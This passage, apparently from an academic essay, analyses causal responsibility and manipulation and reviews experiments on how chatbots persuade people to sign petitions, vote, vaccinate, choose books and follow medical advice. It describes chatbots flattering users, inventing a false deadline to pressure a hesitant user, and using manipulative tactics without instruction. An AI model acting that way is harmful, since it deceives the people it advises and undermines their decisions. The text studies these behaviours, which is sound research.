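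These two ideas can conflict. Suppose Nora was longing to leave Leeds and one encouraging sentence settled the matter. The move was hers because she needed so little prompting. But anyone who had read her messages would have expected her to go, so the sentence still counts as one of the causes. *Novus Actus and Beyond* resolves part of the conflict by denying that a person's readiness to act excuses someone who knowingly exploits it. That seems right for people, but applying it to a chatbot again raises the question of what, if anything, the system knows or intends.

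The article mainly criticizes judges for not following the rule they cite. England's highest court treated a drug user's decision to inject himself as free and informed, although an addict craving the next dose is a standard philosophical example of someone who isn't free. Yet when a gunman was using a hostage as a shield, courts have held that a police officer's deliberate shot didn't break the chain of causation. In another case, a man spent months secretly making his victim doubt his own sanity, then plied him with whisky, hoping he would drink himself to death. The judges said the victim's choice to drink was uninformed, but he knew he was drinking whisky. The article argues that the months of manipulation explain the verdict better than a lack of information does, and that courts should weigh how strongly the earlier person influenced the later one, how predictable the response was and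 what the earlier person intended. No blanket rule can replace these factors because they all come in degrees.

Deciding whether a choice was free also requires a value judgement. Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, points out that we readily say a gun forces someone to act but rarely say a frown does, because we think a life matters more than a moment's disapproval. Applying Hart and Honoré's formula therefore requires some of the moral judgements it seemed to replace.

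On a counterfactual account of causation, a later choice doesn't break the causal chain at all. The basic test, which lawyers call "but for", is whether the outcome would have happened without the earlier act. The forest would not have burned without A's cigarette, so A's act was among the causes, whatever B did later. On an interventionist account, causation depends on how the outcome would change if someone altered the earlier event and let everything else respond. The subtraction for Nora's move applies this test by comparing what happens with and without the conversation, and her decision is then the route by which the text has its effect. Gardner notes that in law too, an earlier actor still makes a causal contribution after a supposed break.

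However, the but-for test is hard to apply to advice. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that people decide on several grounds at once, and we often know only that those grounds together were enough for the decision.

### Making a difference and being responsible

Counterfactual accounts and the autonomy doctrine are mostly about different questions, as an invented example shows. The loading door at the warehouse where Nora works has a 10% chance of opening after midnight on a night when nobody sends the warehouse a message, and a 60% chance on a night when somebody does. Whenever the door opens, a thief steals a pallet of kettles.

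In one version, the message is a command to an electronic lock. In another, it falsely tells the night guard that a driver is trapped inside. In a third, it truthfully tells the guard that a lorry is waiting outside, and the guard checks the schedule before opening the door. The message raises the chance of a theft by fifty percentage points in all three versions, so no one could tell from that figure alone whether it went to a lock or a guard.

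Whether a sender is responsible is a separate question from whether the message made a difference. The person who sent the command to the lock opened the door. The person who invented the trapped driver is in nearly the same position because, as Gardner explains, criminal law treats people who act under certain deceptions as "innocent agents" and compares them to a mechanism such as a spring-gun. But the sender who truthfully reported the lorry did nothing wrong, and if anyone at the warehouse has to answer for the kettles, it is probably whoever left the open door unwatched. A sender can also be responsible when the message made no difference. The story of the trapped driver was a lie even on the nights when the guard would have opened the door anyway.

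Asking what made the difference requires a comparison. Lipton argues that we usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that the answer changes with the alternative. The message explains why the door opened tonight rather than last night. But the warehouse next door received the same message and stayed shut, and the explanation for that difference may be that this guard never telephones to check. Similarly, the chatbot's reply might explain why Nora accepted the job this week rather than next month, while the salary explains why she accepted it at all.

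### What makes influence wrongful

The guard who heard about the lorry and the guard who heard about the trapped driver both made a choice, but the lie undermined one of those choices. Philosophers discuss such cases as manipulation, which they usually contrast with rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He might instead charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants or make her doubt her own judgement. People call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to find a definition that covers them all.

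Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that its targets aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits a surgeon who mentions an operation's 90% survival rate instead of its 10% death rate because patients are then more likely to agree. It doesn't fit a teenager who openly pesters a parent for a new phone, or a guilt trip, whose target usually knows what is going on. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's real intention stays hidden, but the teenager's intention is as obvious as the pestering.

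The definition can also be too broad when applied to chatbots. Hardly any user knows how training shaped a reply. If that ignorance makes an influence hidden, then every reply, even a correct soup recipe, is manipulative.

Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such advertisements worked as well as is popularly believed. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow, because none of Irving's tactics stops Tonya from thinking. It would also exclude almost everything a chatbot writes, since a person has to read and understand the text before it can affect them. Counting any influence that isn't rational would be too broad, because it would make a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet manipulative, and also wearing a suit to an interview. Moti Gorin has a better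 account. He thinks that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons, though it may use the target's reasoning to get its result. A manipulator in this sense would make the same case for Bristol whether or not Bristol was a good idea.

In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers nagging, which works on people who can't bear it, and guilt trips, which work on the conscientious. It also explains why the same sentence can be harmless to one reader and manipulative to another. But it leaves unclear what deception and playing on a weakness, which are rather different, have in common. It also needs an account of what counts as a weakness, since Nora's love for her mother makes her easier to influence, but few people would call it a weakness.

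Judging Nora's case may not require a complete definition of manipulation. Hart and Honoré's formula gave special weight to a free, deliberate and informed choice, and manipulation undermines these qualities. A lie leaves the choice less informed, and panic leaves less room for deliberation. So the more manipulative the influence, the less the choice settles the matter. This also explains why the whisky case was so troubling, even though the victim could read the label on the bottle.

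### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Most of these definitions assume a manipulator who wants something. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how an AI system might manipulate people even if its designers didn't intend it to. They describe possible definitions along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path runs from the system's output, through a person's state of mind, to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, one such path runs from the reply, through the rater's feelings, to the rating, so praise that pleases the rater may increase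 the reward even if it is undeserved. But an incentive to influence people does not by itself amount to manipulation. A program that selects maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, but its purpose is to teach them. Training may also never produce the behaviour that would increase the reward.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about minds. One test they describe, from Henry Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A chatbot that only exchanges messages can observe whether Nora types "all right, I'll accept" but not whether she moves to Bristol, so by this test it might intend her agreement but not her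 move.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, a person who notices the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This seems too neat, because someone can notice a guilt trip, resent it and still give in, even when they have good alternatives. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use guilt trips to make a similar point, and treat covertness as a useful indicator of manipulation rather than a strict requirement.

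One proposal is that an action harms Nora if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying this requires a view of how her life would otherwise have gone and of what counts as better, and people disagree about both. It also implies that someone could manipulate Nora without harming her, for example by tricking her into going to a city that she comes to love.

Of the four, intent is the hardest to apply to chatbots. A definition that requires it needs a way to measure it, and Carroll and colleagues find no agreed method. Without that requirement, a system that tries replies at random and happens to produce one harmful trick counts as a manipulator, even though it may never produce another. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for behaviour that is systematic rather than accidental. A model could learn such behaviour without anyone planning it, because novels and websites contain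 manipulation it can imitate, and raters may approve of a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

Manipulation can also be assessed without looking for intent inside the system. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without intending to, if they intend to get a result and are reckless about how they get it. A company that trains a chatbot to win approval and never checks how it does so might fit that description. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other possible sources of intention, such as the designers, the product or the user, and adds that the system's foreseeable effects might serve in place of intention. This last suggestion resembles negligence. It may be a good basis for holding a company responsible, but a company can foresee that its product will mislead people without intending it to.

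People use "manipulate" both to accuse somebody and to describe a kind of influence. The accusation fits a chatbot only if the chatbot acts in the thick sense, but the description requires much less. If a reply gets Nora to agree by frightening her with something untrue, her choice is as badly informed as if a person had written the reply. The text can therefore be manipulative even if there is no manipulator. Carroll and colleagues insist that the designers remain responsible for safety either way.

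### Three replies to Nora

Nora asks her question on a Tuesday evening, undecided and a little anxious. The Bristol firm's letter gives her until Friday. The chatbot might give any of three replies, each of which ends by recommending that she accept.

One reply gives Nora an accurate argument for moving. The new job pays £4,000 a year more after tax, and the flat she is considering costs £200 a month more than her present one, so she would be £1,600 a year better off. The reply adds that the move will cost money and that she would see her mother less often. Nora can check the sums and decide how much her mother's company matters to her. This is persuasion as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it, because it works through reasons she can consciously evaluate. Training may have given the chatbot an incentive to produce the argument, but that is no objection to a good argument.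 If she moves, the reply is one of the causes, and the decision is still fully hers.

Another reply flatters her, though the chatbot has seen only a few messages about rent. It tells her that she is obviously exceptional, that Leeds has been holding her back and that people with her courage don't hesitate. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, lists "excessive catering" to users as one way of gaining their trust.

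Accounts of manipulation disagree most about this reply. Nora can see the praise, so the influence is hidden only in the sense that she may not notice how much it affects her. She can still reason. But the praise plays on her anxiety and has no bearing on whether the job is a good one. The chatbot could have said the same about staying in Leeds. On Rudinow's account, the praise is manipulative if it works because she is anxious. It is probably manipulative on Gorin's account too, although he requires the failure to track reasons to be deliberate. If she had already accepted the job and wanted some encouragement before telling her mother, much the same words might be harmless, because she would have asked for them and would know what they were for.

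In the remaining reply, the chatbot falsely tells Nora that the firm will withdraw its offer at midnight, so she thinks she has three hours to decide when she has three days. *CogManip* lists such false pressure as a way to amplify a user's anxiety. Because the chatbot deceives and hurries Nora, the reply counts as manipulative on nearly every account, though the hidden-influence view has to explain why the influence counts as hidden when she could easily discover the truth by rereading the letter. If she accepts at ten to twelve without checking, her choice is neither well informed nor very deliberate, so Hart and Honoré's formula would not treat it as a break in the causal chain.

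This one conversation isn't enough to tell whether the chatbot manipulated Nora or made a mistake. Language models sometimes make up details, and deadlines are common in text about job offers. Suppose researchers ran the conversation a thousand times with a hesitant Nora and a thousand times with a Nora who had already decided. If a false deadline appeared in 2% of both sets, it would look like an ordinary error. If it appeared in 2% of conversations with the decided Nora but 30% with the hesitant one, it would look like a tactic. Even then, the model might only be imitating salespeople in its training data, who also mention deadlines when a customer wavers. But the company would still have a systematic pattern to correct, and it wouldn't need to know what, if anything, the model intended.

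The reply that changes the most decisions isn't necessarily the worst one. Suppose that, of every 1,000 undecided people like Nora, 300 would move without any reply, 350 after the flattery, 400 after the false deadline and 450 after the accurate argument. The accurate argument has the largest effect, at fifteen percentage points, compared with ten for the deadline and five for the flattery. A company that wanted its chatbot to influence people as little as possible would therefore remove the accurate argument first, even though it served Nora best.

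## Persuading people to act

The figures for Nora's three replies did not come from an experiment. Experiments since 2024 have shown that conversations with chatbots change what people say they think, but few recorded what people did. In April 2026 a British team reported two large studies that recorded both. The conversations that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting people to act.

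### What people say after a conversation

In the best-known early experiment, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people whether they believed a conspiracy theory and, if so, which one. A language model summarised each answer, the participant rated how strongly they believed the summary, and a model then argued against it over three rounds of messages. Belief fell substantially and was still lower two months later, according to *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), which uses the experiment as a case study.

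The models are now out of date, but researchers still use the same study design. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, complain that most research in this field treats persuasion as a short-term change of attitude, measured by surveys before and after the chat. They went back to the 2024 transcripts to see how people had resisted. One participant told the chatbot that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows", and another that it took anything in writing as the truth. An average attitude score doesn't show this resistance. It also doesn't measure whether people act differently, and someone who stops believing that the moon landings were faked may have no reason to.

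Two much larger sets of studies on politics followed in 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the model tried to persuade them using one of eight strategies. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

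The other study, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, was about elections. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. Lin's team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and one in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs, where the shift reached double digits. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect could be different for people who don't know.

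A rise of ten points on an agreement scale means that the average answer moved by ten points, for example from 50 to 60. It doesn't mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides, let alone that ten of them acted. If every committed Trump supporter moved from 95 to 92, their average would fall by three points, but probably no votes would change.

### Signing a real petition

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured people's actions as well as their opinions. Their two studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Each participant first rated their support for a real petition, and for the organisation behind it, on seven-point scales. One petition asked for seats in Parliament to match how people vote, another for an end to the suffering of mother pigs, and another for action against the risk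 of nuclear war.

Most participants then spent about seven minutes chatting with one of the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The model had instructions to persuade the participant to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth instead had a neutral conversation about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. They used the same interface and later had the same chance to sign, so the novelty of talking to a machine can't explain a difference between the groups.

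The persuasive conversations pressed people to sign and the neutral ones didn't, so part of the effect may come from being asked. A third group that received one polite sentence asking for a signature would have helped to separate the effect of being asked from that of persuasion.

Signing took a little effort. Participants had to go to a separate page, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

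In the first study, which ran in September 2025, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points, a net gain of 197 signers for every thousand people who had a persuasive conversation instead of a neutral one. The researchers had also changed the instructions and some of the petitions between the studies, so the larger increase can't be attributed to six months of progress in AI.

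The effects on money were positive but smaller. Participants in the first study received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation. Those who had the persuasive conversation gave 8 pence more on average. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with that organisation when the researchers offered to send it to another charity. In a duller task, participants could earn the organisation 3 pence per click, for up to 100 clicks. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. This is only one task, but it is a reason not to assume that an effect on signing a petition carries over to more laborious acts.

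All of these effects happened through people and were physically small, amounting to a few keystrokes and a name in a charity's database. They are still actions, and random assignment shows that the conversations caused them. The main reservation is that the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, whereas someone who meets a chatbot with a petition in ordinary life can close the window after the first message.

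### Changing minds without changing deeds

Surprisingly, how much a conversation raised support for the petition had little relation to how much it raised signing. In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested fifteen versions of the persuasive conversation, using five models under three kinds of instruction each. Across these versions, the correlation between the increase in support and the increase in signing was 0.05, where 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 means that they have no such relation. Across the eight strategies in the second study, the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be chance.

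These two correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. With fifteen versions, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight it runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relation could have gone unnoticed. The correlations also compare versions of a conversation, not individuals, so they don't show whether the people whose support rose were the ones who signed.

The results on information are much stronger evidence that a strategy can change attitudes more than others without getting more people to act. In the first study, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But both approaches raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second study, the same instruction was among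 the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points.

Participants also rated how much they had learned. Across the fifteen versions in the first study, these ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with attitude change but −0.15 with signing. The first correlation shows that fifteen versions were enough to detect a strong relation.

Several other strategies produced more signatures than facts did. Having the model help participants plan exactly when, where and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points. Leading them from a shared value to a stated intention and then to a pledge raised it by 20.6 points. A model that could choose freely among all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. But these differences are modest, and even the worst strategy had a large effect. Facts had a clear advantage in changing opinions but none in getting people to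 sign.

This is probably because the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from those who had. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes changed less only because they had no room left to move up the scale, and concluded that this wasn't the case. Political scientists similarly distinguish between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

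Suppose a thousand people discuss a petition against nuclear weapons with a chatbot, and half of them already support it. If the chatbot presents facts, the other half move from "disagree" to "not sure", and 100 of the supporters sign. If it instead discusses how and when to sign, nobody's opinion changes, but 150 of the supporters sign. A researcher who measured attitudes would find a large effect from the first conversation and none from the second, but the campaign would prefer the second because it produced more signatures.

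### What the attitude studies can't show

The 2025 studies are still good evidence about what people say, but they can no longer support conclusions about which kind of chatbot is best at making people act. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that facts changed stated agreement more than other strategies did, that personal tailoring added little and that a conversation worked better than a written message. The first finding has not carried over to petitions, and the others may not either.

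Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots in Lin's election study were better at persuading opponents than at mobilising existing supporters, and that explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive tactics. But the study measured support for a candidate on a scale. A supporter who is already near the top of the scale can hardly move higher, and a reminder might get her to vote without changing her rating. Researchers have to record whether people turn out to know whether a chatbot mobilises them.

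In Nora's case, the effect shrank at each step from reply to action, but that holds only for people who start out undecided. People who already want to do something can skip the early steps, so an experiment on attitudes may find no effect on them even though the conversation gets them to act. A small effect on attitudes therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on behaviour.

### Deeds that cost more

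Getting a daughter vaccinated takes more than the minute and email address needed to sign a petition, but a trial in China found a pattern much like the one with petitions. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls in 180 school classes. HPV causes almost all cervical cancer, and most Chinese families have to pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 to $183 a dose. Parents in a randomly chosen half of the classes could use a chatbot built on GPT-4 for two weeks. By then, 7.1% of them had booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% of the other parents.

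Most of these were appointments that the parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed injections for 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group, so the physical effect was real but much smaller than the headline figure. An injection also depended on more people than a signature does, since the girl had to agree as well as the parent. The researchers sent the chatbot group a link every four days, and these reminders, rather than anything the chatbot wrote, may explain some of the effect.

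The chatbot did not significantly change parents' willingness to vaccinate. About 70% in both groups said afterwards that they were willing, so many parents approved of the vaccine but hadn't acted. Nearly half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional during the trial, compared with 17.6% of the other group. As with the petitions, the conversations seem to have helped willing people to act.

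A chatbot can also strengthen people's intention to act without clearly changing what they do. Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, tested a chatbot on 610 South Asian adults in Hong Kong. It gave scripted replies without a language model, and users could also contact research assistants, so the size of its effects is weak evidence about ChatGPT. But the same people received information about two vaccines, so the results for each can be compared. Immediately after the programme, 57.8% of the chatbot group had been vaccinated against flu, compared with 1.3% of the control group. For COVID-19 the figures were 2.0% and 0.3%, a difference that could be chance, even though the chatbot had initially strengthened people's intention to get that vaccine too.

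*Bloom* (2025) also reports a gap between belief and behaviour, in a four-week fitness app trial. Some users had a language model as a coach, and others had an app without one. The coached users came to believe more strongly that exercise was good for them, and enjoyed it more, but they did not exercise more than the others. Both groups became more active. With only 54 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage, so it doesn't show that such coaching fails.

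Shopping is a different kind of test because the customer has to choose something anyway. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised this only to 26.8%. When the chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% of people chose one. Warning people in advance and labelling the books as sponsored reduced this to 55.5%, but the change was not statistically significant.

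The researchers then offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, since people kept a promoted book about as often as one they had found themselves. That may be right, but most people in every group preferred the dollar. The chatbot strongly influenced which book people chose when they had to choose one, but there is no sign that it made them want a book more. The promoted books were picked at random, so the chatbot's praise had nothing to do with whether a book suited the reader. This is close to what Gorin means by influence that fails to track reasons.

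### Canvassers, and what lasts

Charities pay professional fundraisers to do this kind of persuasion, which makes them a natural standard of comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, and they might do better face to face.

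About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second choice. In the same project's experiments on political opinions, the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

This fading matters less when people need to act only once, because a short-lived influence can be enough. The first gift had already reached Save the Children, and a vaccinated girl stays vaccinated even if her mother forgets why she booked the appointment. A campaign that needs monthly donations, however, would have to keep persuading people.

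Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave large or regular donations and the choice of a candidate to future research. Voting is especially hard to study because the ballot is secret. Researchers can only ask people whom they voted for, although in many places they can check official records to see who voted. The results on petitions suggest that turnout may be more important to measure than choice of candidate, since turnout depends on people who already have a preference.

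### Getting people to talk

Even a very persuasive chatbot has no effect on someone who won't talk to it. Tappin, one of the petition researchers, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that winning people's attention is the larger obstacle to mass persuasion. If a campaign invited 100,000 people to chat about its petition and 1% accepted, it would gain 197 signatures, assuming the conversation worked as well as it did in the second study. A short video that all 100,000 watched would gain 300 if it persuaded three people in every thousand. Tappin also notes that a campaign without a chatbot might have sent an email or a canvasser, so the chatbot may add less than a comparison with a talk about recycling suggests.

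These experiments also differ from everyday use because the researchers told the models to persuade. A person who asks ChatGPT about nuclear weapons is normally talking to a system that hasn't been told to promote a petition. Still, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which measured changes in belief and behaviour in the UK, the US and India, found that models sometimes used manipulative tactics even when their instructions didn't call for any. Some of those tactics were associated with larger changes in participants and others with smaller ones, so a count of manipulative sentences is a poor guide to how much people's behaviour will change.

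The figure of 197 per thousand is therefore an estimate of what a chatbot can do when someone has given it a goal and paid for the listener's time. It can't be applied directly to ChatGPT's ordinary users. But many of them give a chatbot their attention without being paid, because they have come to it for advice.

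## Following a chatbot's advice

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually mean to use the answer. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues report an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a public hospital in Sichuan, in south-west China. The main results come from medical records rather than anyone's memory. Patients who could consult a chatbot before their appointment received fewer prescriptions and more tests.

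### A chatbot before the appointment

In June 2025, the hospital's system sent a chatbot link to a random selection of the patients who booked online. The chatbot, which a startup had built on a general-purpose language model, invited patients to describe their symptoms and reminded them that it did not replace a doctor. Patients booked about a day ahead on average, so they had time to use it. Consultations at the hospital last about nine minutes, and patients see a specialist without first seeing a family doctor, so many have little other guidance.

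The experiment randomised physicians as well as patients. Chen and colleagues assigned 117 of the 179 physicians to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group. They then sent the link for a random half of the appointments with exposed physicians. Comparing the two halves gives the effect of offering the chatbot. Patients in both halves saw the same physicians, so a doctor who prescribes freely can't explain the difference.

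The study included unexposed physicians because a physician who has heard three patients question their antibiotics in one morning might start prescribing fewer to everybody, including patients without the link. Comparing patients with and without the link would then miss part of the effect. But patients without the link had similar outcomes whether their physician was exposed or unexposed, so there is no sign that this happened.

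Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Few messages mentioned drugs or tests, but the chatbot brought up drugs and tests in nearly 60% of its replies each. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. Of the replies that mentioned antibiotics, 87.6% included a warning, for example about side effects or about taking them without a doctor's advice. Warnings were even more common for traditional Chinese medicine, which Chinese public hospitals prescribe widely.

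The physicians' decisions shifted in the direction of the advice. Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Patients spent less on drugs and apparently more on tests, with no detectable change in total spending.

### From the offer to the users

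These figures describe the effect of offering the chatbot, and most patients ignored the offer. They used it before 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. The effect among users is therefore much larger than the effect of the offer, and a division gives an estimate of it:

4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

To see why, take 1,000 visits for which the patient received the link. The patient uses the chatbot in 171 of them and not in the other 829. If the link made no difference to the 829, all 46 missing prescriptions must come from the 171, and 46 is 27% of 171. If the users would otherwise have received prescriptions as often as everyone else, 149 of them would have got one without the chatbot, and 103 did with it. The same calculation for tests gives an increase of about 16 percentage points.

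For the division to be valid, the two groups have to be alike apart from the link. Random assignment should ensure this, and the groups did match on age, sex and occupation. Patients without the link also must not have used this chatbot, which they had no way to do, or been affected by the patients who did. The unexposed physicians help to check for such effects.

The weakest assumption is that the link changed nothing for patients who ignored it. The hospital also sent them a message encouraging them to use the tool, which might have led some to write down their symptoms or ask a different chatbot. There were 829 non-users, so even a small effect on them would matter. If the messages reduced their prescriptions by one percentage point, that would account for about 8 of the 46, and the effect among users would drop to about 22 points.

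This possibility is worth taking seriously because a fall of 27 points is a lot for a single reply to cause. The logs contain 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits, so at least three-quarters of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19 to 34 points for the fall.

The estimate also applies only to the kind of patient who opened the link. Users were younger than non-users, and more likely to be men and to have a formal job.

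### Through a patient and then a physician

Unlike signing a petition, changing a prescription in Sichuan took decisions by two people, the patient and the physician, and the physician had probably never seen the chatbot's text. The patient had to read the reply and bring something from it to the consultation, such as a request for a scan or a reluctance to take more pills. The physician then had to respond by ordering something different. Chen and colleagues did not tell the physicians about the experiment, but about 81% of the users who answered a survey said they had told their physician about the chatbot.

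As expected, the effect depended on the physician. After the experiment, Chen and colleagues asked physicians how helpful they found medical knowledge patients had acquired elsewhere. Among those who answered "very helpful", offering patients the chatbot reduced prescribing by about 10 points and increased testing by about 9. Among the others, prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing hardly changed.

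Chen and colleagues say that the effects were largely absent among physicians who emphasise their own authority. That is too strong for drugs, since their estimates imply that these physicians still prescribed them about three points less often, possibly because a patient can turn down a drug whatever the physician thinks, but only the physician can order a scan. But the physicians' attitudes weren't randomly assigned, and the physicians answered the survey after a month of seeing these patients, so something other than openness may explain the difference.

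Physicians might also have ordered extra tests to protect themselves against complaints from better-informed patients. Chen and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it less likely because the extra tests came mainly from physicians who welcomed patients' input.

The chatbot seems to have influenced what physicians ordered more than what patients did afterwards. Patients with the link bought the prescribed drugs and completed the tests about as often as patients without it. Only 13% of patients responded to the survey. Among them, 84.5% of those with the link said they intended to comply fully with the physician's advice, compared with about 90% of the others.

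Under the autonomy doctrine, only the physician would be responsible for a prescription, even though the chatbot influenced it. Physicians could also use their expertise to reject bad advice, but the experiment can't show whether they did. Chinese hospitals overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been for drugs that patients needed.

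### Saying that one followed the advice

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covered a wider range of decisions but relied on participants' own reports. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, since a chatbot discussing a hobby such as board games will usually recommend some to try.

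Giving GPT-4o personal details about the participant raised the figure slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. The stakes seemed to make little difference. When the advice concerned something consequential or hard to reverse, more than 60% still said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying because it suggests that people don't become more careful when a mistake would do more harm. But the researchers did not assign the stakes at random, and the people who discussed serious problems may have differed in other ways.

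The 75.6% includes some people who would have done the same thing without the conversation, just as Nora might have moved to Bristol anyway, so it doesn't measure how many acted because GPT-4o recommended it. Comparing them with the hobby group can't show how many would have acted anyway, because that group received different advice. A smaller problem is that participants were reporting on themselves to the researchers who had arranged the conversation, and some may have wanted to give a helpful answer.

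The trial gives better evidence on whether the advice helped people, since everyone answered the same questions about mood and health. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately after the conversation than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to cheer up.

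These results describe one conversation, so they are weak evidence about people who rely on a chatbot for years. The researchers also filtered out replies that their software flagged as harmful. Even without the filter, the trial would have been too small to measure outcomes as rare as the deaths that some people allege followed a chatbot's medical advice.

Nobody in the trial took their problem to another person, and people might follow a friend's advice just as often. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from a chatbot with advice from a person on a single decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

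People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they gave £25.80 on average after talking to it, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The experiment had about 570 participants, including the advisers, which was too few to rule out a moderate effect. The human advisers weren't experts, and about a third of the people they advised didn't believe they were talking to a human.

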